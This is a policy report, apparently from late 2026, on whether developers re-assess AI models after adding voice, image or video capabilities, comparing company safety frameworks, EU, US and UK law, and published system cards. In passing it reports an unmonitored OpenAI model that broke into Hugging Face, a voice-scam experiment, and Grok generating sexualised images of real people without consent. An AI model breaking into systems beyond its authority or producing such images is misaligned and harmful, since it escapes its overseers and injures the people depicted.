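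Google is less clear about who makes these decisions. When a model has reached a threshold, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google does not identify that body or say who judges whether a later version has changed enough to need an assessment. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the update overall but calls its new governance section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

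| Framework | Is modality named? | What prompts a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No | Any non-trivial capability change, including a more than twofold increase in effective compute | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No | A new frontier model, or a change that could plausibly take a product over a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether doubtful cases are covered; leadership decides on release |
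| OpenAI, May 2026 | No | A material increase in risk; a check every six months; optional lighter tests | OpenAI, with oversight by the board of its Irish company for EU purposes |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes, as one characteristic to consider | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material capability increase | An unnamed "governance function" accepts remaining risks |

### Anthropic's scheduled reports

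Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy set capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, the company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, describing its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm and the protections against that harm.

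Unlike the other triggers, a schedule does not require anyone to decide that a particular feature matters. It can also catch a series of small improvements that would not individually prompt an assessment. OpenAI released Images 2.5 and 2.6 eight weeks apart, so a six-monthly report on such a product might include three versions. But if the schedule were the only trigger, people could use a new video feature for up to six months before a report covered it.

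According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 29 April, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps oversee the company, request an external review of a Risk Report. It also requires the Trust's approval of the reviewers Anthropic chooses. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, may ask for independent expert opinions but does not have to. The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and still has sections on external review and the timing of Risk Reports.

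### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's triggers may soon change. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, which Constantin reported was mostly from December 2023. OpenAI still used the old thresholds on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and it does not appear to have published a finished replacement by early December.

OpenAI's publications since then focus on training and the stages before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that the company should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

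If the new framework follows this pattern, it could cover some modalities earlier than the old one. For example, OpenAI would have to consider the risks of live video before training a frontier model on it with reinforcement learning, instead of just before launch. But a feature that OpenAI added to a released model without such training might not prompt a review at any of these stages, so OpenAI would still need a rule like the 2025 clause on new features.

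### How much discretion developers should have

Developers have good reasons to want discretion. Most new features, such as another preset voice, have no plausible connection to a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often than before and needed tests that could keep up. Requiring a full set of tests for every feature would take experts away from the models most likely to be dangerous.

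A fixed rule could also lead developers to test the wrong releases. If OpenAI had tested for biological risk only when it added a modality, it would have tested GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, when the underlying model was rated Low in biology. It would not have tested Images 2.0 a year later, because image output was no longer new, even though an expert judged pictures from that release potentially useful to a novice. A trigger based on capability can cover improvements within a modality as well as new modalities.

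Developers can also satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 framework, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily meet them while making them worthless. For instance, a developer required to "test in the new modality" could have a synthetic voice read out its old written questions. This would comply but miss the failures that depend on how a real person sounds.

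But discretion relies on developers judging their own models accurately. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since replaced that judgement with a fixed rule to monitor all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, although this adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. The incident did not involve a new modality, but deciding that a new feature needs no test also requires predicting what a model can do.

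Competition can also influence these decisions. Google launched live video one day before OpenAI did in December 2024, and companies competing this closely have a strong incentive to conclude that their existing tests are sufficient. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, but only if the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

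Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed criticism of this discretion in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined which actions the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands, where a demand is a requirement that nobody can bypass. They concluded that it requests some tests but demands none, because the chief executive can bypass both the tests and the advisory group's recommendations.

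Coggins and colleagues also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. It requests at least some testing for three and research for another three. It only allows OpenAI to run tests for the other 18, which include fraud and targeted manipulation, disinformation and surveillance, loss of privacy, and overreliance on AI. These are the risks that voices, pictures and cameras most obviously affect, so OpenAI could follow the framework fully and still do little to assess many new modalities.

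The broader conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing is less damaging than it sounds, because a company can ignore or rewrite any voluntary policy. Google's and Anthropic's policies would probably fail by this standard too. The study also does not show that OpenAI skipped tests. Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, for many risks outside the framework, including whether they refused harmful requests containing images and whether they identified people.

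The objection to discretion is strongest when a developer decides not to test, because that decision usually leaves no public record. Such records matter more when developers have more flexibility. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the basic design principle of Anthropic's new policy, and that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

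A fixed rule could instead require a developer that adds a modality to explain which earlier results it is relying on, why they still apply and what would change that conclusion. OpenAI did most of this for GPT-Live in a short part of the system card. Such an explanation would take far less work than repeating the tests, and someone at the company would have to consider before launch whether the earlier results still apply.

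## What the law requires when a modality is added

A developer can change its own safety framework, as OpenAI is doing, but not its legal obligations. By December 2026, two kinds of law could affect a developer that adds a modality to an assessed model. The EU and California regulate the most capable AI models, mainly to prevent disasters. The EU and the UK regulate online services and require some companies to assess a major new function before launching it.

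### Modalities in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely. The European Commission can place a model in this group. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, the computing power used to train it, and its input and output modalities.

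The annex also refers to capability thresholds "for each modality" (Springlex, *Annex XIII*). This suggests the Commission could compare an image generator with other image generators instead of with the best text models. Standalone products such as Sora could then fall under the strict rules.

Annex XIII determines which models the strict rules cover, not when a developer must reassess one. If the rules already cover a text model, the annex creates no new duty when the developer adds speech output.

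Two other annexes, XI and XII, require developers to document the modality and format of a model's inputs and outputs. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) commit to keeping this documentation up to date. A developer that adds image output therefore has to record the change, but it can do that without testing what the images might help someone do.

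### When a developer must update its Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists "capabilities to process multiple modalities" as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside hacking, persuasion and the use of tools. A company that signs this chapter must consider these sources when it identifies its model's risks, though it may conclude that a modality adds little risk.

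Signatories also run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and must justify. The Code's examples include dates, stages of development, computing power and changes in who can use the model. Modality is not among the examples, though a developer could choose it as a trigger point.

A stricter rule applies to the Model Report. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. The change could be, for example, in the model's capabilities or in how products use the model. OpenAI's governance document largely repeats this rule.

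Adding a modality counts as a change in capabilities, because the Code lists the processing of several modalities as a capability. Whether the change is material depends on why the developer accepted the model's risks. Adding image or video input undermines the developer's reasoning if it relied on a filter that reads every request as text, but probably doesn't if it relied on the model knowing too little biology to help anyone cause harm.

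When a deliberate change requires an update, the developer must finish both the new report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. This avoids the delay that a six-monthly schedule allows. The Code lets the developer reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but the developer has to work out which parts those are.

The Code also requires developers' tests to match how they expect people to use the model, including in products they are planning. Written questions alone would hardly match a product that processes live video. But the Code's examples concern tools and supporting software, so a developer could argue that the Code leaves it free to choose the modality of its tests.

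Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most tests in these assessments, and they normally require outside evaluators as well. Images 2.6 came eight weeks after Images 2.5, so OpenAI could not easily do such an assessment for every version.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. One exemption in the Code applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) "have not changed". A model that has gained video input would not meet this condition, although another exemption might still apply. OpenAI's governance document has a looser condition, requiring only that capabilities have not materially changed.

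### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers can avoid some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The Code sets three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
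- The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in architecture or safeguards, that it could expect to increase the risk materially.

Suppose a developer adds live video to an assessed text model and uses the text version as the reference. If the quick tests are all text-based, the two versions will probably score about the same. But the developer must also consider whether video creates a new route to harm. It could reasonably conclude that video does not create one for cyberattacks. In biology, however, a beginner getting live help at the laboratory bench is plausibly a different scenario from a beginner reading instructions, and the developer would have to explain why the difference does not matter.

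Developers apply the label to one risk at a time, so a video model could qualify for it on cyberattack risk but not on biological risk. The Code also requires a wide safety margin where developers are uncertain, as they would be about how much video helps a beginner.

The choice of reference model is a weaker point. A model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. GPT-4o is old enough to qualify, although OpenAI tested it for dangerous capabilities mainly in text.

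Outsiders may not be able to check any of these judgements. Model Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and need not publish one for a similarly safe or safer model.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the report must include, such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and "modalities of output".

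That list does not include input modalities, so a developer that added speech output would have to list audio but would not have to mention new image or video input. In biology, visual input may add more risk than speech output, since a beginner might gain more from showing a model a failed experiment than from hearing its answer aloud.

The law leaves it to large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified". One company could count any new modality as a substantial modification, while another could count only large gains in capability. A developer might therefore add image output to a released model and conclude that no new report is required.

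Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also assess and manage catastrophic risks. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's governance document uses similar figures.

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, one exemption covers information that a model outputs in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source". This could matter for pictures and speech. For example, a diagram based on a published laboratory protocol contains the same facts as the protocol but might be easier for a beginner to follow. The exemption covers the diagram if "form" refers to the facts, but if it refers to the presentation, a developer may have to consider what the diagram adds.

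The penalties are small for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a later copy of the California Assembly's analysis (2025).

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to releases before then. Because Hochul and the legislature agreed to bring its text close to California's, it will probably require a similar report, including the model's output modalities, when a developer substantially modifies a model.

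### Laws on online services

The EU's Digital Services Act covers websites and apps rather than models. Each year, the largest services must assess the risks they create in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also make a separate assessment before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The UK has a similar rule for services where people share content with each other. Under section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company must carry out a further assessment of illegal content before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". The Act has a matching duty for risks to children.

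Both rules depend on how much a change affects the risks, not on modality. A new voice or image feature needs an assessment if it changes the risks enough, and so does a new use of an existing modality. The British rule probably covers more features, because "significant" is a lower bar than "critical". It is also easier to apply than a frontier law's trigger in one respect, since the company does not have to know whether the model itself has become more capable.

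### Grok's image editing on X

The best test of these rules so far is xAI's chatbot Grok, which the social network X offers to its users. X has used Grok to generate text and images since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). By late 2025, users could also have Grok edit a photograph of a real person with a short prompt.

X therefore already had image output. The harm came from combining it with image input, which let users generate images from a stranger's photograph. A rule that applied only when a model first gained image output would not have covered this combination.

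People used the feature to undress women and children. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these images showed people who appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

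Putting Grok inside a social network made the problem worse. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* points out that this gave Grok's image abilities a much wider audience than the separate chatbot had. Users could also make and publish a picture in the same place.

On 14 January 2026, X announced that xAI had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", as Jones reported for the German broadcaster DW. But in June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images of people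 even when users told it the subjects had not consented.

### What regulators allege about prior assessment

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, including harm from gender-based violence, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying functions with a critical impact. According to Jones, a senior Commission official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had made no such assessment.

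Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Based on the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and belonged in the reports in either case. X might answer that Grok is a separate service it did not have to cover. The Commission has not yet ruled on this point, which will matter to any platform that builds in another company's model.

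An assessment would not necessarily have prevented the harm. In one of its reports, X acknowledged that people who share child abuse images work hard to evade its controls, yet rated the spread of such images a "low risk item". A company that judges its risks this way could have assessed Grok and launched it unchanged. A content and misuse test would have been more useful. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting, clothed adult, asked Grok to undress them, and found the problem within minutes.

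Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began an investigation two weeks before the Commission. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had carried out an updated risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. The duty to assess illegal content began on 16 March 2025, when Grok was already generating images on X, so Ofcom would have to identify a significant change that X made after that date.

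Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI, which it determined on 3 February was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that current UK law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots. The duty to assess a photo-editing function may therefore apply when a model is offered on X but not when the same model is offered as a standalone chatbot.

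Neither investigation had reached a decision by early December. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as still open. In its last update, on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content and related complaints, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence that X broke the law. It planned another update before the end of the year.

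### Catastrophic harm and harm to individuals

California's frontier law would have done little about Grok's images, because the harm they caused falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A transparency report from xAI would have listed images as one of the model's outputs, but the law would not have required the company to test whether the model would generate images that undressed people.

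The EU's Code, by Samwald and colleagues, covers more, and includes child abuse images and intimate images made without consent among the risks that developers should draw on when they list what could go wrong. But the only risks developers must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They can leave out any other risk they conclude is not systemic. One test is whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much less capable models can alter a photograph to make someone appear undressed.

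Service laws have the opposite weakness, because they suit harms that regulators can see on a platform, such as an abusive picture in someone's feed. In a private conversation, a model could give someone a diagram that helps them make a toxin, and this might leave no trace on the platform. A developer that adds image output to a capable model may therefore need two assessments, one of the model and one of the product.

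EU lawmakers have since addressed images like Grok's more directly, by banning AI "nudification" tools. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 and does not depend on how well a company judges its own risks. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed it and argues that regulators should first enforce the rules they already had. The slow Grok investigation supports her concern about enforcement, but a clear ban may also be easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks properly.

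### Which duties regulators have enforced

By early December 2026, most of these duties were in force, but no regulator appears to have penalised a company for adding a modality or an AI function without a new assessment.

| Law | What prompts a new assessment or report | In force | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, using the voluntary Code | A change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks | Since August 2025 | No public penalty apparent |
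| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Since January 2026 | No public penalty apparent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably much the same as in California | Due in January 2027 | None possible yet |
| EU Digital Services Act | A new function with a critical impact on risks, and a yearly schedule | Yes, for designated services such as X | Grok case undecided |
| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change to the service | Since March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for children | Grok case undecided |

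The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect before the Commission could enforce them. Its enforcement power began only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Four months later, it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will interpret "material".

The Commission and Ofcom have taken more action against services. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but for breaking transparency rules. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will support Musk's challenge to the fine. Ofcom had fined an AI nudification site by January 2026, but for weak age checks.

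Regulators are paying more attention to poor risk assessments. On 3 December, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including those that used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In the UK, Ofcom opened its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026) on 6 October. Neither case concerns adding a modality to a model, but both could show how thorough an assessment has to be.

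On 31 August the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services with extra duties under the Digital Services Act, as Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reported. These duties begin four months after a service is designated, so they should apply to ChatGPT from around the end of December 2026. If OpenAI then adds live video to GPT-Live, it may have to assess how the feature could harm people in the EU before launching it, even if the underlying model has not changed.

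## Which developers re-tested their models

No law in force by December 2026 requires developers to re-test a model simply because they have added a modality. Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to re-test, and the safety documents they chose to publish are the best public evidence of what they did.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published enough to allow a comparison of their releases from 2023 to 2026. The comparison does not cover Google's live voice models, OpenAI's Sora, or any models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft or Chinese developers, so it cannot show whether those models were tested more or less than the ones it covers.

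For each kind of severe risk, what a developer published about a release usually fits one of these descriptions:

- Tested: the developer ran a dangerous-capability test on the changed product and published the outcome.
- Judged unnecessary: the developer ran no test and explained why.
- Inherited: the developer relied on the result of an earlier or related model.
- Nothing published: the developer did not mention the risk. It may still have run tests.

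Some releases fit two of these categories. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it inherited the model's earlier results and also gave a reason for not testing again. A standalone generator such as Sora has no text model's results to inherit, so its developer can only test it, explain why testing is unnecessary, or publish nothing.

The table leaves two recent OpenAI releases, GPT-Live-1.1 and Images 2.6, unclassified. Both have their own system cards, so "nothing published" would be wrong.

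| Release | Date | Modality | Content and misuse tests | Dangerous-capability tests | Done in the new modality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with vision (OpenAI) | Sept 2023 | Image input | New tests, with scores | Weapons and self-replication inherited from GPT-4, with a reason | No |
| GPT-4o voice (OpenAI) | July 2024 | Audio input and output | New tests, with scores | Persuasion tested and rated Low for voice; other categories tested mainly in text | Only persuasion |
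| GPT-4o live video (OpenAI) | Dec 2024 | Video input | Outside testers tried video; no scores | Nothing published about video | Not stated |
| GPT-4o images (OpenAI) | March 2025 | Image output | New tests, with scores | Inherited from GPT-4o, without reasons | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | Nov 2025 | Image output | Tests described, no scores | Inherited from Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Images 1.5 (OpenAI) | Dec 2025 | Image output | No separate card apparent | No separate card apparent | Not stated |
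| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Google) | Feb 2026 | Image output | Google ran its own tests | Inherited from Gemini 3.1 Pro, supported by assessments that Google did not describe | Not stated |
| Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Image output | New tests, with scores | Biology tested, possible help to novices; cyberattack and self-improvement judged unnecessary | Biology |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Audio input and output | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | Not stated |
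| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | May 2026 | Video output with sound | Tests described, no scores | No result; a link to Gemini 3 Pro's report | Not stated |
| GPT-Live-1 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Audio input and output | New tests, with scores | High judged implausible without delegation; self-improvement tests judged unnecessary | No test reported |
| Images 2.5 (OpenAI) | Sept 2026 | Image output | New tests, with scores | Biology and cyberattack tested and below High; self-improvement judged unnecessary | Biology and cyberattack |
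| GPT-Live-1.1 (OpenAI) | Oct 2026 | Audio input and output | Separate card, unclassified | Separate card, unclassified | Unclassified |
| Images 2.6 (OpenAI) | Nov 2026 | Image output, now with animation | Separate card, unclassified | Separate card, unclassified | Unclassified |

OpenAI reported testing the new modality for a severe risk in three of these releases. None of Google's three cards describes such a test, although the assessments of Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which its card does not describe, could have included one.

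### Google's image generators

In the card for Gemini 3 Pro Image, the sentence on severe risks begins, "We evaluated Gemini 3 Pro for Frontier Safety and reported the results", which refers to the language model. A little earlier, Google DeepMind writes "we perform testing following the guidelines", meaning those in its safety framework, but doesn't name the model it tests. A reader skimming the card could easily conclude that the image generator had itself been tested.

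Google measured the quality of the generator's pictures by having people judge pictures from several image models. It used their judgements to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their results against each other. Google ran its own new model with web search turned on.

| What people judged | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
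| Infographics | 1268 | 1162 | 1087 |
| Factual accuracy in educational pictures | 1169 | 1050 | 1084 |
| Editing charts | 1209 | 971 | 994 |
| Rendering text | 1198 | 997 | 1150 |

On the usual Elo scale, the infographics ratings mean that people would prefer the new model's picture to its predecessor's about 65% of the time and to GPT-Image 1's about 74%.

A useful laboratory diagram also needs these abilities. Five months later, OpenAI's bioweapons expert found a few infographics from Images 2.0 accurate enough to potentially help a novice. The ratings do not show that Google's model could have produced similar ones. People may prefer a picture because it looks better, and Google listed factual accuracy among the model's remaining weaknesses. But Google had measured a large improvement in the kind of output most relevant to biology, which was a good reason to have an expert review some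 of the pictures.

Web search weakens the case for relying on Gemini 3 Pro's assessment a little further. The model's knowledge ends in January 2025, but with search on it can add newer or more specialised facts to an image. Gemini 3 Pro's assessment would cover those facts only if Google had let Gemini 3 Pro search during testing too.

Still, Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of Google's critical capability levels. If it was far below them in biology, adding images was unlikely to bring it up to them. The image model's card does not give the margin but refers readers to a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro.

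Google writes these cards as supplements to the language model's card, so relying on the parent model's risk results may not have been a separate safety decision. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, it also refers readers to the parent model's card for the training data, the architecture and the rules on acceptable use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* similarly reports separate tests of picture quality and refers to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card for other matters. This avoids repetition and is harmless for training data, but for severe risks it lets Google avoid addressing whether the parent's result still applies.

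Google came closest to answering that question for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, because it made a claim about the image model itself. But it did not say whether it had looked at pictures, given the model written questions or compared general benchmark scores.

### Gemini Omni Flash and video

Google released Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026 as a step towards models that can "create and edit anything from any input". It accepts text, images, audio and video, and produces video with sound. Users can also edit a video by describing the changes they want.

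Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the content and misuse tests in general terms and contains no scores. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model misbehave, and Google also ran automated attacks. Google looked for both deliberate misuse and harmful results from innocent requests.

Google's documentation for Omni Flash also contains no statement about severe risks. Google links to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro but does not explain how that report relates to the video model. It does not name the language model it built Omni Flash on, writing only that Omni Flash "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". Readers might guess that Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results, but Google does not state this for Omni Flash, although it did for Gemini 3 Pro Image.

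A month earlier, Google had published the version of its safety framework that names modality as a factor in deciding whether a model needs a new assessment. Google may well have considered modality for Omni Flash, but the framework does not require it to publish its conclusion, so outsiders can learn little from the card.

However, Google did hold back one feature because of a risk from the new modality. Omni Flash can edit a video to change what the people in it say. Google wrote that "for now, we are restricting this capability" while it works out how to offer it safely. Someone with unrestricted access could replace the words in a genuine recording of a chief executive, which might deceive employees more easily than a wholly invented video.

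Restricting the feature probably protects people better than a test score would, as long as the restriction works. OpenAI took a similar approach in May 2024, when it released GPT-4o's text features and held back its audio. In both cases the company acted on worries about everyday misuse, so a card with nothing about severe risks does not mean the company ignored the modality.

Google also postponed publishing the model's performance results until it offered Omni Flash to developers and business customers. By then the public could already use it in the Gemini app and on YouTube. The results would have been useful for a severe-risk assessment because outsiders could have checked whether the model could show a procedure accurately. Google did list complex motion and perfectly accurate text among the model's remaining weaknesses, and both weaknesses would limit an instructional video.

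### OpenAI's voice models for developers

OpenAI has published much less evidence on voice for products that it sells to other developers. It released GPT-Realtime-2 on 7 May 2026 through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning".

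The announcement's short safety section describes protections instead of tests. Automated classifiers monitor conversations and can halt them. Developers may not use the output for spam or deception, must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and can add their own safeguards. OpenAI gives no scores for unsafe answers and does not mention its safety framework. But this is a product announcement, not a system card, so OpenAI may have tested the model without reporting it there.

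The omission matters because OpenAI's later argument for GPT-Live would not have worked for GPT-Realtime-2. In July, OpenAI reasoned that GPT-Live's voice models posed little cybersecurity risk because they had little access to tools. GPT-Realtime-2 can call several tools at once, and OpenAI promoted it for voice agents that carry out tasks. OpenAI described the model's reasoning as in the same class as GPT-5's, so it could have argued that the model was no more capable than a text model it had already assessed, but it did not do so in the announcement.

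OpenAI also raised the amount of text and audio GPT-Realtime-2 can take into account from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, so it can handle longer conversations. This could affect how well its refusals hold, because some users keep pushing over a long conversation, as OpenAI noted in the GPT-Live card. A test with single spoken questions would reveal little about how a model behaves after half an hour of such pressure.

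OpenAI brought GPT-Live-1 to the API on 10 September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* lists custom voices and telephone support among the additions. The July card describes the model as people used it in ChatGPT, where OpenAI chose the voices and the models GPT-Live could delegate to. It does not cover custom voices or telephone support.

Developer-supplied voices and telephone support are both relevant to fraud. In 2024, OpenAI protected people from imitation by limiting GPT-4o to preset voices and checking its speech against the chosen one. If a developer supplies the voice, that check can confirm only that the model is using the voice it was given, so OpenAI would also need to know that the voice's owner had agreed. Telephone support puts the model on the channel that scam callers use. Neither addition changes the model's knowledge of biology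 or hacking, so OpenAI could reasonably keep its July conclusions on those subjects while still needing new misuse tests.

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放*, 2026). The new version recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. In the scam experiment by Fang and colleagues, many calls failed because the model misheard details such as passwords, so more reliable recognition could help fraudsters as well as legitimate call centres.

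Developers can also choose which model handles the work that GPT-Live-1.1 delegates, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI's main argument in July was that delegated work comes with the safeguards of its own flagship models. But when a developer chooses the model, the work comes with that model's safeguards. These may be just as good, but OpenAI can no longer assume so unless it limits the choice or checks the conversation itself.

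OpenAI published a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. The change in delegation is a good case for checking the kind of reasoning OpenAI used in July, because a product can lose the protection that justified skipping a test even if its modalities stay the same.

The voice models have also become much more capable. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1, set to reason at length, scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, up from 45.3% for the older voice mode. The case for a biology test was stronger than OpenAI's short explanation suggests if GPT-Live-1 achieved this score alone. But if GPT-5.5 supplied many of the answers, the voice model may have much weaker scientific ability, and OpenAI's reliance on GPT-5.5's safeguards makes more sense.

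### Comparing one version with the next

A score is more informative when the developer also runs the old model on the same test. OpenAI did this for the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. It used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and counted how often such a picture got past every safeguard.

| Forbidden pictures that users would have seen | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
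| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

The new models look slightly safer overall, but OpenAI found none of these differences statistically significant. Wrongdoing was the only listed category in which both new models did worse than Images 2.0. Its percentages are consistent with 7, 8 and 6 pictures out of 245, a difference of only one or two pictures. Testing 245 pictures is enough to detect a collapse in the safeguards but not a small change.

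OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported that forbidden pictures that got past the safeguards made up about 0.9% of all pictures in the standard mode. In September, OpenAI gave 1.64% for the same version, most likely because the set of prompts was different or harder. Without the September figure, readers could have compared Flare's 1.41% with the April figure and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's safeguards had got worse.

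OpenAI published no such comparison for biology. It did not report how Images 2.0 would have done on the September test or what an expert thought of pictures from the new models. It is therefore unclear whether Images 2.5 is more or less capable than the version that led OpenAI to add its biological safeguards. Running the older model through the adapted questions would have taken little effort and given part of the answer.

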